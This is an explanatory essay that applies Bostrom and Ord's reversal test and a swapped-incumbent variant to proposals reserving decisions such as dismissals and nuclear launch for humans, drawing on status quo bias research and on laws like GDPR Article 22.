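# The reversal test and proposals to keep decisions in human hands

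## What is the reversal test, and which decisions would people keep for humans?

The reversal test is a method for checking whether someone prefers an arrangement only because it is already in place. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised it in *The Reversal Test* (2006) for a debate about enhancing human intelligence, and they offered it as a general tool for spotting what psychologists call status quo bias. It is also relevant to a newer debate about artificial intelligence. Some laws and proposals reserve certain decisions for humans, such as whether to dismiss an employee or launch a nuclear weapon, and some of their supporters would keep those decisions with humans even if an AI system made them better. Applying the test here means asking whether anyone would argue for giving these decisions to humans if AI systems already made them.

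If a supporter answers no, her preference for human decision-makers seems to depend on the accident that humans decide today. If she answers yes, she should be able to say what humans would bring that is worth the change. The question imagines a different incumbent, meaning whoever makes a given kind of decision now, so a convenient name for it is the swapped-incumbent version of the reversal test. Bostrom and Ord did not write this version. Their examples concern quantities that can go up or down, such as intelligence and life span, and who decides is not obviously a quantity.

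### Status quo bias and the evidence for it

Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the present state of affairs. The word "inappropriate" matters because people often have good grounds for leaving things alone. In a well-known experiment they describe, experimenters randomly gave students either a decorated mug or a large chocolate bar, then let everyone trade. About 90 percent kept what they had, although roughly half should have been holding the gift they liked less. Bostrom and Ord do not rely on this result, because the students may have grown fond of their mugs, which would not be a mistake. They are concerned with cases in which a person wrongly judges one option to be better than another because it is the existing one.

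They think that fondness is a less likely explanation of two other studies. In the earlier one, *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave a questionnaire of decision problems to 486 students, most of them in the first year of an MBA. In one problem, the student inherits money from a great-uncle and chooses among four investments: a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. In the neutral version, the inheritance is a sum of money. In the others, the great-uncle has already put a significant part of it into one of the four investments, and the student is told that taxes and broker's fees on any change would be insignificant. Since the four options are the same in every version, the great-uncle's choice should make no difference. But 47 percent of students chose municipal bonds when told the money was already in them, compared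 with 32 percent in the neutral version and 21 percent when told it was in something else.

Bostrom and Ord summarise this by saying that an alternative became much more popular once it had the status quo label. That is fair to the questionnaire as a whole and rather generous to the investment question. The other three investments also did best as the existing option, but by margins too small to rule out chance, given that only 18 to 45 students saw any one of them in that position. The claim about popularity, as Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, make clear, comes from pooling all the different questions. Samuelson and Zeckhauser did that pooling with a simple equation. If N is the share of people who choose an option in the neutral version, then

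- its share as the existing option is about 0.17 + 0.83N;
- its share as a rival to the existing option is about 0.83N.

Two options that would split people evenly therefore end up at about 59 to 41 in favour of whichever is already in place. Samuelson and Zeckhauser use an election between an officeholder and a challenger as a metaphor for this. The equation also implies that being in place helps unpopular options most. An option that 10 percent would choose in a neutral setting rises to about 25 percent, while one that 90 percent would choose hardly changes.

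Another of their questions comes close to a swapped-incumbent design. Students imagined running a consulting firm that could move between an older office building and a newer, more convenient one, with the new landlord paying the moving costs. One group started in the old building and said how much extra rent they would pay to move to the new one. The other group started in the new building and said how large a rent cut they would need to move to the old one. When converted to the same base, the average answers were about 10 percent of the rent for people starting in the old building and about 22 percent for people starting in the new one. Both versions described the same two buildings, and the researchers changed only which one the firm already occupied.

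These were small groups of students answering hypothetical questions for no money, so it is reasonable to ask whether the results hold up. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, judged that the original study had too few participants per version to measure the effects reliably. They registered their plans in advance and put two of the questions to 311 online participants. A year later they put the same two and another two to 316 more. The bias appeared in three of the four questions, including the one about investments, although several of the individual differences in that question again fell short of statistical significance. It did not appear consistently when people chose the colour of a new car. Xiao and colleagues suggest this is because changing a colour takes one word to the dealer, whereas in the other scenarios participants could imagine costs of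 changing that the text had not ruled out. If they are right, some of the apparent bias in these experiments is a response to switching costs, the real costs of a change, rather than mere reluctance to change.

The other study that Bostrom and Ord rely on concerns people who had experience of what they were choosing. *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo* (Hartman, Doane and Woo, 1991) surveyed electricity customers in California, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Each customer chose among six combinations of reliability and price, including their current service. Among customers with reliable power, 60.2 percent preferred their own service, and only 5.7 percent preferred the other group's unreliable service at rates 30 percent lower. Among customers with unreliable power, 58.3 percent preferred their own service, and only 5.8 percent would have paid 30 percent more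 for the reliable kind.

These customers were not randomly assigned to their service, though Kahneman and colleagues report that the groups differed little in income and consumption. They concede that people with frequent outages may have learned to cope with them, which would make keeping the same service sensible. They add that coping cannot explain the mug experiments or the questionnaires, where nobody had time to adapt. The electricity survey is more realistic than the questionnaires but less controlled, which is probably why Bostrom and Ord call the evidence "suggestive" and appeal to a much larger literature that supports it.

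Kahneman and colleagues trace the bias to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. They put the ratio at about two to one for small and moderate sums of money. Nearly every change brings some losses along with its gains, so people who count losses double will tend to stay where they are, and may well not notice that they are doing so. When Samuelson and Zeckhauser explained their results to their students, most readily accepted that the group had shown the bias but were slightly sceptical that they would fall for it themselves. This is a good reason to want a test that does not depend on introspection.

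### Raising and lowering intelligence

Bostrom and Ord joined a debate about a hypothetical technology that raises human intelligence, is medically safe and is cheap enough for general use. They asked whether its long-term consequences would be good on balance. Many critics thought not, because cleverer people might get bored more quickly, compete harder or invent more dangerous weapons, and because the technology would deepen inequality if only some people had access. Defenders of enhancement suspected that these worries came from a dislike of novelty, and critics could reply that the defenders were biased towards it. No one can calculate the long-term effects of such a change, so both sides rely on intuition at some point, and bias can distort their intuitions.

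Bostrom and Ord proposed testing objections to raising human intelligence by asking whether it would be good to use some safe method to *lower* it. Nearly everyone who opposes raising intelligence would oppose that too. This leaves them with the odd view that human intelligence is at just the level where either a little more or a little less would make society worse.

The reversal test applies to someone who thinks that changing a certain quantity in one direction would have bad consequences overall, and that changing it in the opposite direction would too. They need to explain why no change to the quantity could improve matters. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

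The reasoning rests on the idea of a local optimum. Imagine a graph whose horizontal axis shows the quantity, *x*, and whose curve, *G(x)*, shows how good the overall consequences are. A local optimum is a peak of the curve, where both *G(x + s)* and *G(x − s)* are lower than *G(x)* for any small step *s*. A curve that covers a wide range of values has only a few peaks, and at almost every other point a small step one way makes things worse and a small step the other way makes them better. Someone who rejects both directions is therefore claiming that the present value sits on one of the few peaks, which would be quite a coincidence. The test is less conclusive for very large changes because, as Bostrom and Ord note, a wide stretch of the curve is more likely to contain a peak than a narrow one.

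The blog Philosophical Disquisitions gives the example of people who oppose both raising a speed limit from 60 to 70 miles per hour and cutting it to 50. They then have to explain why 60 is the best limit. It is suspicious that the current value happens to be best only if no person or process has tuned it towards what is good. If traffic engineers had chosen 60 by weighing deaths against journey times, it would be no surprise that the limit was close to the best one, and citing their work would be an adequate answer.

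Usually the person who proposes a change has to justify it, but under the reversal test, a person who opposes change in both directions has to justify the present value. Failing to do so is grounds for suspecting status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord say that people can often give such a justification. Making everyone four inches taller, for instance, would bring no obvious benefit and would mean adjusting clothes, buildings and vehicles, so someone could reasonably reject it without wanting people to be shorter. The philosopher Michael Sandel, a prominent critic of genetic enhancement, may also pass the test, because he seems to think that parents already have too much influence over what their children are like and so is not defending the present level.

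The United States President's Council on Bioethics did less well. Its report *Beyond Therapy* expressed doubts about much longer lives and said that it would not want shorter ones either. It then denied that the present average life span was ideal, but did not pursue the subject. Bostrom and Ord think a council that rejects both longer and shorter lives owes its readers an argument for the length in between. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that they describe this burden of proof unclearly, miss one way of meeting it, and overestimate the range of cases in which the test is useful.

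Bostrom and Ord consider four replies that a critic of enhancement might make, and reject each of them for the case of intelligence:

- Evolution may already have tuned the quantity, as it plausibly has the size of the heart relative to the body, but they answer that modern life makes very different demands on the mind from those under which humans evolved.
- Switching costs may exceed the benefits, which could justify the United States in keeping its old units of measurement, but they answer that such costs come once while the benefits of greater intelligence would last.
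- The risks may be too great to take, but they answer that an uncertain change can also turn out better than anyone expected, and that cleverer people might be better at averting disasters.
- On a person-affecting view of ethics, which counts only benefits to people who exist or will exist whatever we do, there may be no reason to create cleverer people, but they answer that holders of this view still have to explain why it would be wrong to select for lower intelligence.

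### The poisoned water supply

Status quo bias can also distort judgements about switching costs and risk, since a person who likes things as they are can easily exaggerate both. Bostrom and Ord therefore added a longer version, the double reversal test, which asks whether a change made to offset a temporary harm should be kept once the harm has passed.

Bostrom and Ord imagine that a chemical has got into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage in the whole population. No one can remove it, and there is no other source of water. Scientists have developed a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by exactly the amount the chemical will take away. Bostrom and Ord say people should surely take it. Many years later, the chemical starts to disappear. As the brain damage gradually heals, the effect of the therapy will remain, so everyone will end up more intelligent than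 people were before the poisoning. Bostrom and Ord ask whether people should prevent this by pouring more of the chemical into the water, or by having surgery to keep their intelligence where it is.

Almost nobody would add the poison. But without it, the population keeps the same raised intelligence it would have had if it had taken the therapy in a world with clean water. If that outcome is good in the story, it is hard to see why it would be bad if the water had never been poisoned. Anyone who accepts it in the story has already weighed the risks and the disruption of living among cleverer people, so Bostrom and Ord think this version answers all four replies at once.

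The story works because it separates two meanings of "the status quo" that usually coincide. It can mean the present level of some quantity, which people protect by taking the therapy when the poison arrives. It can also mean whatever happens if nobody intervenes, which people protect by doing nothing when the poison leaves. Someone who opposed enhancement because she valued the present level of intelligence ought to want that level back once the poison has gone. If she is content to let intelligence rise, she probably cared about something other than the level.

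Bostrom and Ord grant that the people in the story, having had years to get used to the therapy, could find keeping it less disturbing than we would find starting it. They doubt that this effect would be large enough to decide anything. They also consider the worry that enhancing people directly would set a precedent for further enhancement. In reply, they imagine a series of poisonings, each followed by therapy and recovery, that leaves intelligence far above today's level, and they ask at which point anyone ought to have stopped. They concede that the two cases may differ in ways that have nothing to do with consequences. Allowing intelligence to rise is a different act from raising it, and some moral views treat that difference as important.

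### Decisions that people would keep for humans

A reserved decision is one that a proposal keeps for humans even if an AI system would decide better. Several existing texts require a human decision-maker, some much more strictly than others.

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The standard example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human step in and can contest the outcome. In December 2023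 the EU's Court of Justice extended the article's reach in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, ruling that a computed credit score itself counts as an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the article, with new wording that would let companies automate decisions needed for a contract even where a human could have made them.

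California's legislature passed the No Robo Bosses Act of 2026, by Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney, in the final hours of its session. According to the California State Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*, the bill would bar employers from firing or disciplining a worker based solely on an AI system's determination. If an automated system was the main evaluator, a human would have to review and corroborate its conclusion. Workers could find out whether their employer had used AI against them and ask to see the data behind the decision. The governor can veto a bill after it passes, and Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reports that Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier version in October 2025, saying that he shared McNerney's concerns but found the rules overly broad.

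The third text is a very short statement from November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They made no exceptions like those Article 22 allows. They signed no treaty and set up no way to check compliance. The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, so it doesn't rule out AI in the warning systems that inform that decision.

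None of these three texts makes human involvement depend on how well the AI system performs. A person can invoke Article 22 against an automated decision whether it is accurate or careless. Readers can therefore easily miss that people support such rules for two quite different reasons.

Suppose a supporter of the California bill thinks that software for rating workers makes too many mistakes. If a later system made fewer mistakes than human managers, she would not object to a handover, the move of a decision from a human to an AI system. She can also answer the swapped-incumbent question consistently. If unreliable software already decided who lost their jobs, she would want a handback, the reverse move, for the same reason she now opposes a handover. Someone who doubts that anyone can yet tell whether the software decides better is in much the same position, because good enough evidence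 would remove the doubt.

A supporter may think that an employer owes a dismissed worker a decision by another human being, however good the software is. Better software would not weaken this view, which is the test's main target. If software had handled dismissals for twenty years and had sacked fewer people unfairly than managers used to, she would have to campaign for a return to human managers to be consistent, knowing that more workers would lose their jobs unfairly as a result. If she would do that, her reason for favouring human decision-makers doesn't depend on who decides now. If she would leave the software in charge, her present view needs some further defence, which switching costs might supply. She could also argue that dismissal by software wrongs the worker whatever its results. The test applies less to that argument, because Bostrom and Ord limited it to judgements about consequences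 and accepted that other moral constraints might apply. They thought it could still check any claims about consequences that such a person makes.

The two reasons are harder to separate in the case of nuclear weapons. Many people who want human control presumably fear that a machine would mistake a false alarm for an attack, which is a worry about quality. But no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so there is hardly any record that could show an AI system would decide better. Better evidence would remove this kind of doubt about dismissals, but for nuclear weapons the doubt may last indefinitely.

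## Can a test made for a sliding scale be applied to who decides?

Bostrom and Ord say that their heuristic works in principle for any proposed change in a continuous parameter, a quantity that can vary smoothly along a range. Choosing between a human manager and software looks more like choosing between two cities, with no quantity to raise or lower. Anyone who wants to apply the original test to decisions about dismissals or nuclear weapons therefore has to find such a quantity in the choice first.

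The most obvious scale to test is the share of a class of decisions that AI systems make. An employer who dismisses 100 people a year could let software decide none of the cases, 30 of them or all 100. Bostrom and Ord apply their test to a similar scale, the amount of control parents have over their children's traits. Some critics of genetic enhancement complain that it would give parents too much. Bostrom and Ord answer that parents already have a good deal of control, through their choice of partner, the timing of pregnancies, the mother's diet and how they raise their children. Anyone who thinks more control would be bad should be ready to say whether less would be good. If parents' control comes in degrees, so does the part software plays in an employer's decisions.

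### A share that is already zero

Suppose software decides 30 percent of a bank's small loan applications, and a manager opposes both raising the share to 40 percent and cutting it to 20. The original test works here as it does for speed limits. The manager has to explain why 30 percent is the right figure. She may well be able to, for instance by showing that about 30 percent of applications are routine.

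Reserving a decision for humans puts it at the end of the scale. The California bill would keep the share of dismissals that software decides alone at zero, and the statement by Biden and Xi has the same aim for the use of nuclear weapons. A share can't go below zero, so supporters are never in the odd position of rejecting both an increase and a decrease.

The reasoning behind the test also fails at zero, because it depends on peaks being rare. A value in the middle of the scale is a peak only if the curve of overall consequences rises up to it and falls after it, but zero is a peak if the curve falls from there. If someone knew only that the curve was as likely to slope up as down at any given point, then for small steps the chance that a particular mid-scale value was a peak would be close to nil, while the chance that zero was one would be a half. Zero can be both the present and the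 best amount of lead in drinking water without this being an unlikely coincidence.

Bostrom and Ord discuss a related case involving inequality. If a person's welfare is exactly average, either raising or lowering it would make society less equal. Judging both changes to be worse for equality therefore doesn't require status quo bias.

A critic of reserving decisions for humans can try to supply the missing direction by considering a wider class of decisions than dismissals. Employers also use software to sort job applications and draw up shifts, so its share of all employment decisions is above zero and could fall as well as rise. The critic can then ask whether the line between what software may and may not decide should move either way. A supporter who wants the line exactly where software use has reached today needs to explain why, especially if she defended a different line five years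 ago. She may have a good reason, such as that people can lose their homes after a dismissal but usually not because of a bad shift pattern. If that's her reason, she would draw the line in the same place however much software employers were using.

The wider class raises a new difficulty because the share of decisions that software makes doesn't determine which ones it makes. Thirty percent could be the easiest cases or the hardest, and the consequences would be very different. The graph therefore has no single curve until someone ranks the decisions, for instance by how much is at stake.

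The weight that people give to a software recommendation is sometimes a better quantity to use. The Court of Justice's ruling on SCHUFA depended on whether lenders "draw strongly" on a computed credit score, which is a matter of degree. Lenders that already use scores could rely on them more or less, and anyone who opposes both changes has to defend the present weight. The original test therefore applies to much of what surrounds a reserved decision, but not to the decision itself.

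The reversal test is also of little use for judging complete handovers, because it is less conclusive for large changes and going from a share of zero to a share of one is the largest change possible. Suppose dismissals go best when managers and software each decide half the cases, and this arrangement has an overall value of 80, while leaving every case to either side has a value of 50. Someone who believed this would see no reason to switch entirely from managers to software, or from software to managers. If a critic asked her only about these two extremes, she would seem attached to whatever was in place, although she would prefer an even split in both situations. Bostrom and Ord suggest comparing policies in pairs when there are several to choose from, which would reveal that preference.

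### Changing the starting point

Asking "what if AI were the incumbent?" avoids the problem of zero because it involves no second direction. It keeps the same two options and changes which one is already in place. The EA Forum's *Reversal test*, a reference page on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists this heuristic separately from the two that Bostrom and Ord devised. Someone thinking of moving to a new city can imagine already living there and ask whether she would move to the city where she actually lives. An investor wondering whether to sell an asset can ask whether he would buy it if he didn't own it.

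Philosophers and lawyers used this device before it had a name. In *Therapeutic Forgetting*, Kolber (2006) responds to the President's Council on Bioethics' doubts about drugs that dampen traumatic memories. He imagines a planet called Dearth, whose inhabitants are very like humans but suffer less from such memories. A new drug would make their bad memories as vivid and persistent as a typical human's. Kolber grants that the drug might make life on Dearth richer in some sense, but he thinks most people would agree that nobody should have to take it. He argues that if Dearthlings may avoid traumatic memories by not taking a pill, humans should be allowed to avoid them by taking one. Otherwise, the objection to memory-dampening drugs begins to look like "an unprincipled taboo on pill taking".

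Bostrom and Ord would instead have asked the Council whether people should take a drug that made their bad memories *more* vivid than they are now. That question involves three levels of vividness (less than now, the present level and more than now), and the person answering always starts from the present level. Kolber's story involves only two levels, human and Dearthling, and he changes which one people start from. For decisions, the original test would compare the present share made by AI with a higher and a lower share. The swapped-incumbent version compares human with AI decision-makers twice, from opposite starting points.

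Writers have often blurred this difference. Kolber calls Bostrom and Ord's test a more generalizable version of his own thought experiment. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, says that swapping the starting point "amounts to" their test. He is discussing the experience machine, an imaginary device that the philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974. It would give anyone who plugged into it whatever experiences they liked, for life, and most people who consider the offer turn it down. In Weijers's variation, you learn that you have been living in such a machine all along. You visit reality and find it slightly dull, with nearly all your friends and family either missing or in their own machines. You can stay, or take a pill that sends you back to your old life with no memory of the visit. Weijers says far more people choose the machine in this version,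 and early experiments support him.

Both tests are meant to detect status quo bias, but they rely on different reasoning. Bostrom and Ord's test needs an ordered scale with few local optima, but it shifts the burden of proof to anyone who rejects both an increase and a decrease. The swapped-incumbent version needs no scale, so it works for cities and decision-makers. It rests on the simpler principle that if one option is better than another, it is still better when the other came first, unless switching has drawbacks of its own. Someone who would keep humans in charge in our world, but keep AI systems in charge in a world where they already decide, has to point to such a drawback or to some other difference between the two worlds.

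Those other differences are the method's weakness. Weijers accepts that people imagining Nozick's original offer may worry that the machine will crash, whereas people who have apparently lived in one for decades won't, and that someone might go back to the machine because she loves the people she knows there. He answers the worry about crashes by saying that Nozick's story rules them out, so it's irrational to give them weight. That rule is reasonable in a thought experiment about what makes a life go well but a poor one for legislation, as Weijers half admits when he says that anyone offered a real machine should demand very strong evidence that it was safe.

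Someone who imagines that software has handled dismissals for twenty years will probably also imagine that engineers have fixed the early faults, that tribunals have learned how to hear appeals and that nothing terrible has happened. If she would then leave the software in charge, its record may be part of the reason. A supporter of the California bill can consistently trust software with that record but not the software on sale today. To isolate the effect of incumbency, a critic has to compare two worlds in which software has the same record, one where managers still decide and the software has proved itself in twenty years of trials that affected nobody, and one where the software has made the decisions for those twenty years.

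### Are people and institutions adjustable in this way?

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann rejected the whole approach a year after it appeared, in *If and Then* (2007), a critique of ethical debates about remote technologies. He thought Bostrom and Ord's test offered a false choice between believing that human nature can't be improved and endorsing cognitive enhancement. He conceded that this complaint did not apply straightforwardly to the double reversal test, but objected that the poison story showed no understanding of ethical approaches that see human beings as historical creatures and therefore reject the idea that a person is a set of parameters that "can be optimized in isolation of each other".

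Taken literally, this objection is about persons, and it has little force against changing who decides, since an employer can send ten more cases to software by changing a setting. Bostrom and Ord also have a partial answer, because their curve shows overall consequences. If cleverer people wanted different jobs and friends, the height of the curve would already reflect the effects. Likewise, a curve for the share of decisions made by AI would include any effect of a larger share on managers' skills or workers' trust.

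The part about history is harder to answer. Suppose managers decide every dismissal at two firms, but one firm has always worked this way and the other has just switched off software that did the job for twenty years. Both have an AI share of zero, but the second firm's managers have never dismissed anyone. A curve has only one height at zero, so it can't describe both firms. This is a bigger problem for the swapped-incumbent version than for the original test, because imagining AI as the incumbent means imagining that different history.

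Nordmann also objected that the test shifts the burden of proof. People who warn about global warming have to produce evidence, he wrote, while Bostrom and Ord expect people to justify not preparing for a future that nobody can know. He compared this to creationists who want equal standing for their doctrine because biologists can't offer absolute proof of evolution. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since Bostrom and Ord ask only for a reason and say which kinds they would accept. But Nordmann was right to criticize what he called "if and then", in which a speaker begins with a technology that might exist and ends by treating it as something that demands a response. His complaint has little force against credit scoring, which lenders already use, but a machine that would judge better than a president whether to launch nuclear weapons is still hypothetical. A supporter of human control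 can assume such a machine for the sake of argument without granting that anyone has built one or could show that they had.

### What the patterns of answers mean

An example can help show what someone's answers to the swapped-incumbent question can prove. Humans and the AI system each get a merit score for how good it would be overall to have them decide. Whoever has the job now gets a few extra points for the pull towards the incumbent, which may come from bias, real switching costs or both. If *H* is human merit, *A* is AI merit and *p* is the pull, then human incumbents keep the job when *H + p* is greater than *A*, and an AI incumbent keeps it when *A + p* is greater than *H*. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

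| Human merit | AI merit | Pull | Where humans decide now | Where AI decides now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 3 | Humans stay, 11 to 10 | AI stays, 13 to 8 |
| 14 | 10 | 3 | Humans stay, 17 to 10 | Humans take over, 14 to 13 |
| 8 | 12 | 3 | AI takes over, 12 to 11 | AI stays, 15 to 8 |

Suppose human control has a merit of 8, AI control has a merit of 10, and a person favors whichever is already in place by 3 points. She will then keep humans where humans decide and keep the AI where the AI decides. These answers show only that her preference depends on who is in place. If the 3 points are entirely bias, the AI should take over where humans decide now, because 10 is more than 8. If they are entirely a real switching cost, she is right to oppose a change in both cases. Handing decisions to the AI would yield 10 minus 3, or 7, which is worse than keeping humans at 8, and handing them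 back to humans would yield 8 minus 3, or 5, which is worse than keeping the AI at 10.

If the pull is a mixture, with one of the three points a real loss from switching and the other two bias, a handover is worth 9 and refusing it is an error. In general, bias produces a wrong refusal when the AI's lead is larger than the real loss from switching but smaller than that loss and the bias added together. Bias can therefore be present without making the decision wrong, so an argument against reserving a decision for humans has to estimate the loss from switching as well as detect the bias.

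The scores must also cover the same period. If the AI's lead of 2 points recurs every year and the loss of 3 points from switching happens only once, the gains from a handover exceed the loss during the second year. A defense of the present arrangement based on the losses from switching therefore works only if those losses are large compared with the gains from years of better decisions, or if they recur.

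The stay-put pattern also doesn't show which side is better. If the merits were swapped, so that humans scored 10 and the AI scored 8, the answers would be the same. A critic who finds this pattern in the answers of a supporter of reserved decisions therefore can't conclude that AI systems should decide. People in a world run by AI systems would be just as attached to them, and the critic would have equal grounds for suspecting that preference.

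With human merit at 14, humans keep the decision where they make it now and get it back where they don't. Someone who gives this answer is claiming an incumbency-independent reason, one that holds no matter who decides now, so status quo bias no longer explains her view. She could still be wrong, since 14 is only her estimate. If managers' judgement is worth 8 and the software's is worth 10, she also has to say what supplies the other six points of human merit. Perhaps a worker can argue with a manager, or the manager has to answer to somebody for the result. Whatever she names has to be worth the extra unfair dismissals.

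Someone who prefers the AI in both worlds doesn't support reserving the decision for humans. Some people might always favour whichever side isn't currently deciding. They might have the bias towards novelty that opponents of enhancement could accuse its defenders of, or they might just know the current decision-maker's faults and not the other's.

All of these answers come from one person imagining two situations, so they are easy to make consistent. Anyone who sees where the question is heading can say she would campaign for human managers, and she may even believe it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students also doubted that they were biased, and Weijers stresses that people can't observe the sources of their intuitive judgements. Consistent answers are therefore weak evidence that bias is absent. Experimenters get better evidence by giving the two situations to different people, who can't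 make their answers match.

Lastly, the table assumes that merit is the same in both worlds, and Nordmann's point about history gives reason to doubt this. Suppose humans score 14 today against the AI's 10, but would score only 9 after twenty years without practice. A sensible person would then keep humans in this world and keep the AI in the other, even without bias or switching costs. Anyone who reads the stay-put pattern as a sign of bias has to rule out this explanation as well.

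### A flood of cases

Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test can also be adapted to decisions. Suppose an office hears appeals over disability benefits, and its human caseworkers' decisions score 90. A recession brings a flood of appeals, the caseworkers have to rush, and the score drops to 80. The office brings in an AI system that adds 10 points in any conditions, which restores the score to 90. Two years later, the flood ends, and the office would now score 100 with the AI and 90 without it. The question is then whether the office should remove the AI.

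It seems perverse to switch off a system that improves decisions just to return to a familiar level of error. If the AI should stay, then by the reasoning of the poison story the office should have adopted it before the recession, because an office with a normal caseload and the AI system scores 100 whether or not its caseload ever surged. Anyone who opposed the system then because 90 seemed good enough, but wants to keep it now, has been inconsistent.

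Supporters of reserved decisions usually have a different objection, which the story answers less well. Opponents of enhancement wanted to keep intelligence at its present level, and the gene therapy did that while the poison was in the water. A supporter of human decisions wants to keep a human decision-maker, not a score of 90 on benefits appeals, and she lost that when the AI started work. She can accept the system as the lesser evil during the flood and want it gone afterwards, for the same reason she first opposed it. The story works against her only if the score measures everything she cares about.

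A strict supporter might even refuse the AI during the flood. The double reversal test would then not apply to her, because it assumes that people would accept the first intervention. But her consistency would leave claimants with decisions worth 80 for two years when they could have had decisions worth 90.

The disruption also comes at a different time. In the poison story, much of it comes at the end, when the poison clears and society has to adapt to cleverer people. The benefits office pays to install the system, retrain staff and rewrite its procedures at the start, when the flood arrives. By the time the flood ends, that money has been spent, and keeping the AI costs much less than adopting it would have in quiet times. So an official could reasonably keep a system she would not have bought without the emergency. But if the extra 10 points continue for many years, they will eventually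 cover almost any starting cost, and the system would probably have been worth buying without the emergency too.

The official will also have learned from two years of results that the system adds 10 points, which she didn't know before the recession. Refusing an untried system and keeping a proven one is ordinary caution. So the office could have run a trial before the recession, but that is a much weaker conclusion than saying it should have handed over the decisions.

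Another assumption is that the AI adds 10 points both during the flood and afterwards. Help is often most useful when people are overwhelmed. If the system added 10 points during the flood but only one afterwards, and running and supervising it used up three points a year, the office should switch it off once the flood is over. Bostrom and Ord accept this kind of answer for body height, which they see no benefit in raising for its own sake. They say that if some factor threatened to make everyone shorter, there might be reason to give people growth hormone, and if the factor later disappeared, there might be reason to stop. They add that the example isn't realistic, but it does show that the test can favour undoing a temporary measure.

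### Powers that people hand back

Temporary political powers are a closer comparison for questions about who decides. In a crisis, the Roman Republic could put a dictator in charge for up to six months. According to Roman tradition, Cincinnatus left his farm to take the post, won his war in about two weeks and resigned at once. Later generations admired him for resigning, and nobody argued that his success meant he should have stayed in power.

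The same numbers from the benefits office fit this case. Suppose a republic's ordinary government scores 90 in peacetime and 80 in a war, when debate is too slow, and a single leader would add 10 points in both. After the war, the leader would score 100 and the ordinary government 90. Most people would still want the leader to give the powers back, even if the leader had used them well. If that judgement is sound, wanting to remove the AI after the flood isn't automatically a sign of status quo bias either, and we can't assume that the double reversal test's answer in the poison story also holds here.

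One explanation is that two good years in an emergency are weak evidence of what happens later, since the leader may change once there is no war to win, or a worse successor may inherit the powers. Another is that keeping the powers sets a bad precedent. Bostrom and Ord answer this worry about intelligence by demanding proof that one intervention would lead to others and that those would be bad. Defenders of time limits on emergency powers can plausibly offer both. Unlike a chemical in the water supply, powers that outlast an emergency give future leaders a reason to prolong or invent emergencies, and give legislatures a reason to refuse powers that are really needed.

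Bostrom and Ord's series of poisonings also leads to a different conclusion when applied to power instead of intelligence. With intelligence, it's hard to name a point at which people should have stopped. But if each of a series of wars left the leader with a few more powers, the result would be a dictatorship nobody had chosen, and citizens would have had good reason to stop the process early. Something similar could happen with AI systems if each flood of cases, first in benefits, then in tax, then in the courts, left another kind of decision to software. Even if each step improved the scores, the people affected might object to the total.

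The comparison with emergency powers is limited because a leader can refuse to give up power, whereas software for benefits appeals has no interest of its own in being kept. The agency that runs the software or the company that sells it may have such an interest, and officials who no longer have the staff to do without it may defend it. A supporter of human decisions who cites emergency powers should therefore say who would abuse the arrangement and how. If her worry is about consequences, it belongs in the score. The AI then adds less than 10 points in quiet times, and the two sides disagree about a number they could try to estimate. If she thinks claimants have a right to a human decision whatever the results, no score will include that right.

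## What is the case that keeping decisions human is only habit?

Critics of reserving decisions for humans suspect that people believe in a right to a human decision because humans have always decided, and that anyone who had grown up with automated decisions would find the idea odd. Patrick Meier, who works on robotics for humanitarian aid, told a story based on a similar suspicion in *Reverse Robotics* (2016), on his blog iRevolutions.

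On his Planet AI, cars, ships and planes steer themselves, and people can hardly imagine manual control. A PhD student wakes in a panic from a nightmare in which every machine needs a person to tell it what to do. In that world, she would need weeks of practice before she could steer to her university. The 36-minute trip would take about 100 minutes, because she wouldn't dare go much faster than 30 kilometres an hour instead of the usual 100. She pictures millions dying in collisions, and relief workers, including her fiancée, struggling to get food and medicine to disaster areas. She calms down once a self-driving vehicle has taken her to campus in 35 minutes and 48 seconds, exactly as on her 372 earlier rides.

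Meier wrote the story for readers who find autonomous robots insane, and he says people on Planet AI would feel the same way about our human-operated machines. If each population would recoil from the other's arrangement, neither reaction is evidence about which arrangement is better, and people should compare safety records instead. Meier says that human error accounts for over 80 percent of plane accidents and 90 percent of car accidents. He asks whether the reader would rather live on Earth or on Planet AI, all else being equal.

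The story is less even-handed than that question. Much of the student's terror comes from never having steered anything, in a city built for machines that travel at 100 kilometres an hour. Those are difficulties of switching, and an adult on Earth who has driven for years faces none of them. A fairer comparison would have Earth's drivers wake to find their steering wheels gone. The accident figures also don't show that machines are safer, because a machine that never made a human error could still make errors of its own. Only crash rates can show which driver is safer.

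### Applying a concern to both sides

In a short essay on status quo bias, I. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor who works on AI in health care, proposes that anyone who has a concern about a new proposal should apply the same concern to the status quo. This rule is harder to dismiss than a test that requires imagining another planet. For example, critics of medical AI point out that models trained on skewed data can be less accurate for African American patients than for white ones. Cohen agrees that this is bad, but doctors who don't use AI may also hold assumptions about African American patients that affect diagnosis and treatment.

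Cohen says that whether a model would produce less bias than current practice is not "the only right question". Privacy, transparency and liability may count against the model, and some people see a moral difference between acting in a way that leaves bias in place and failing to act.

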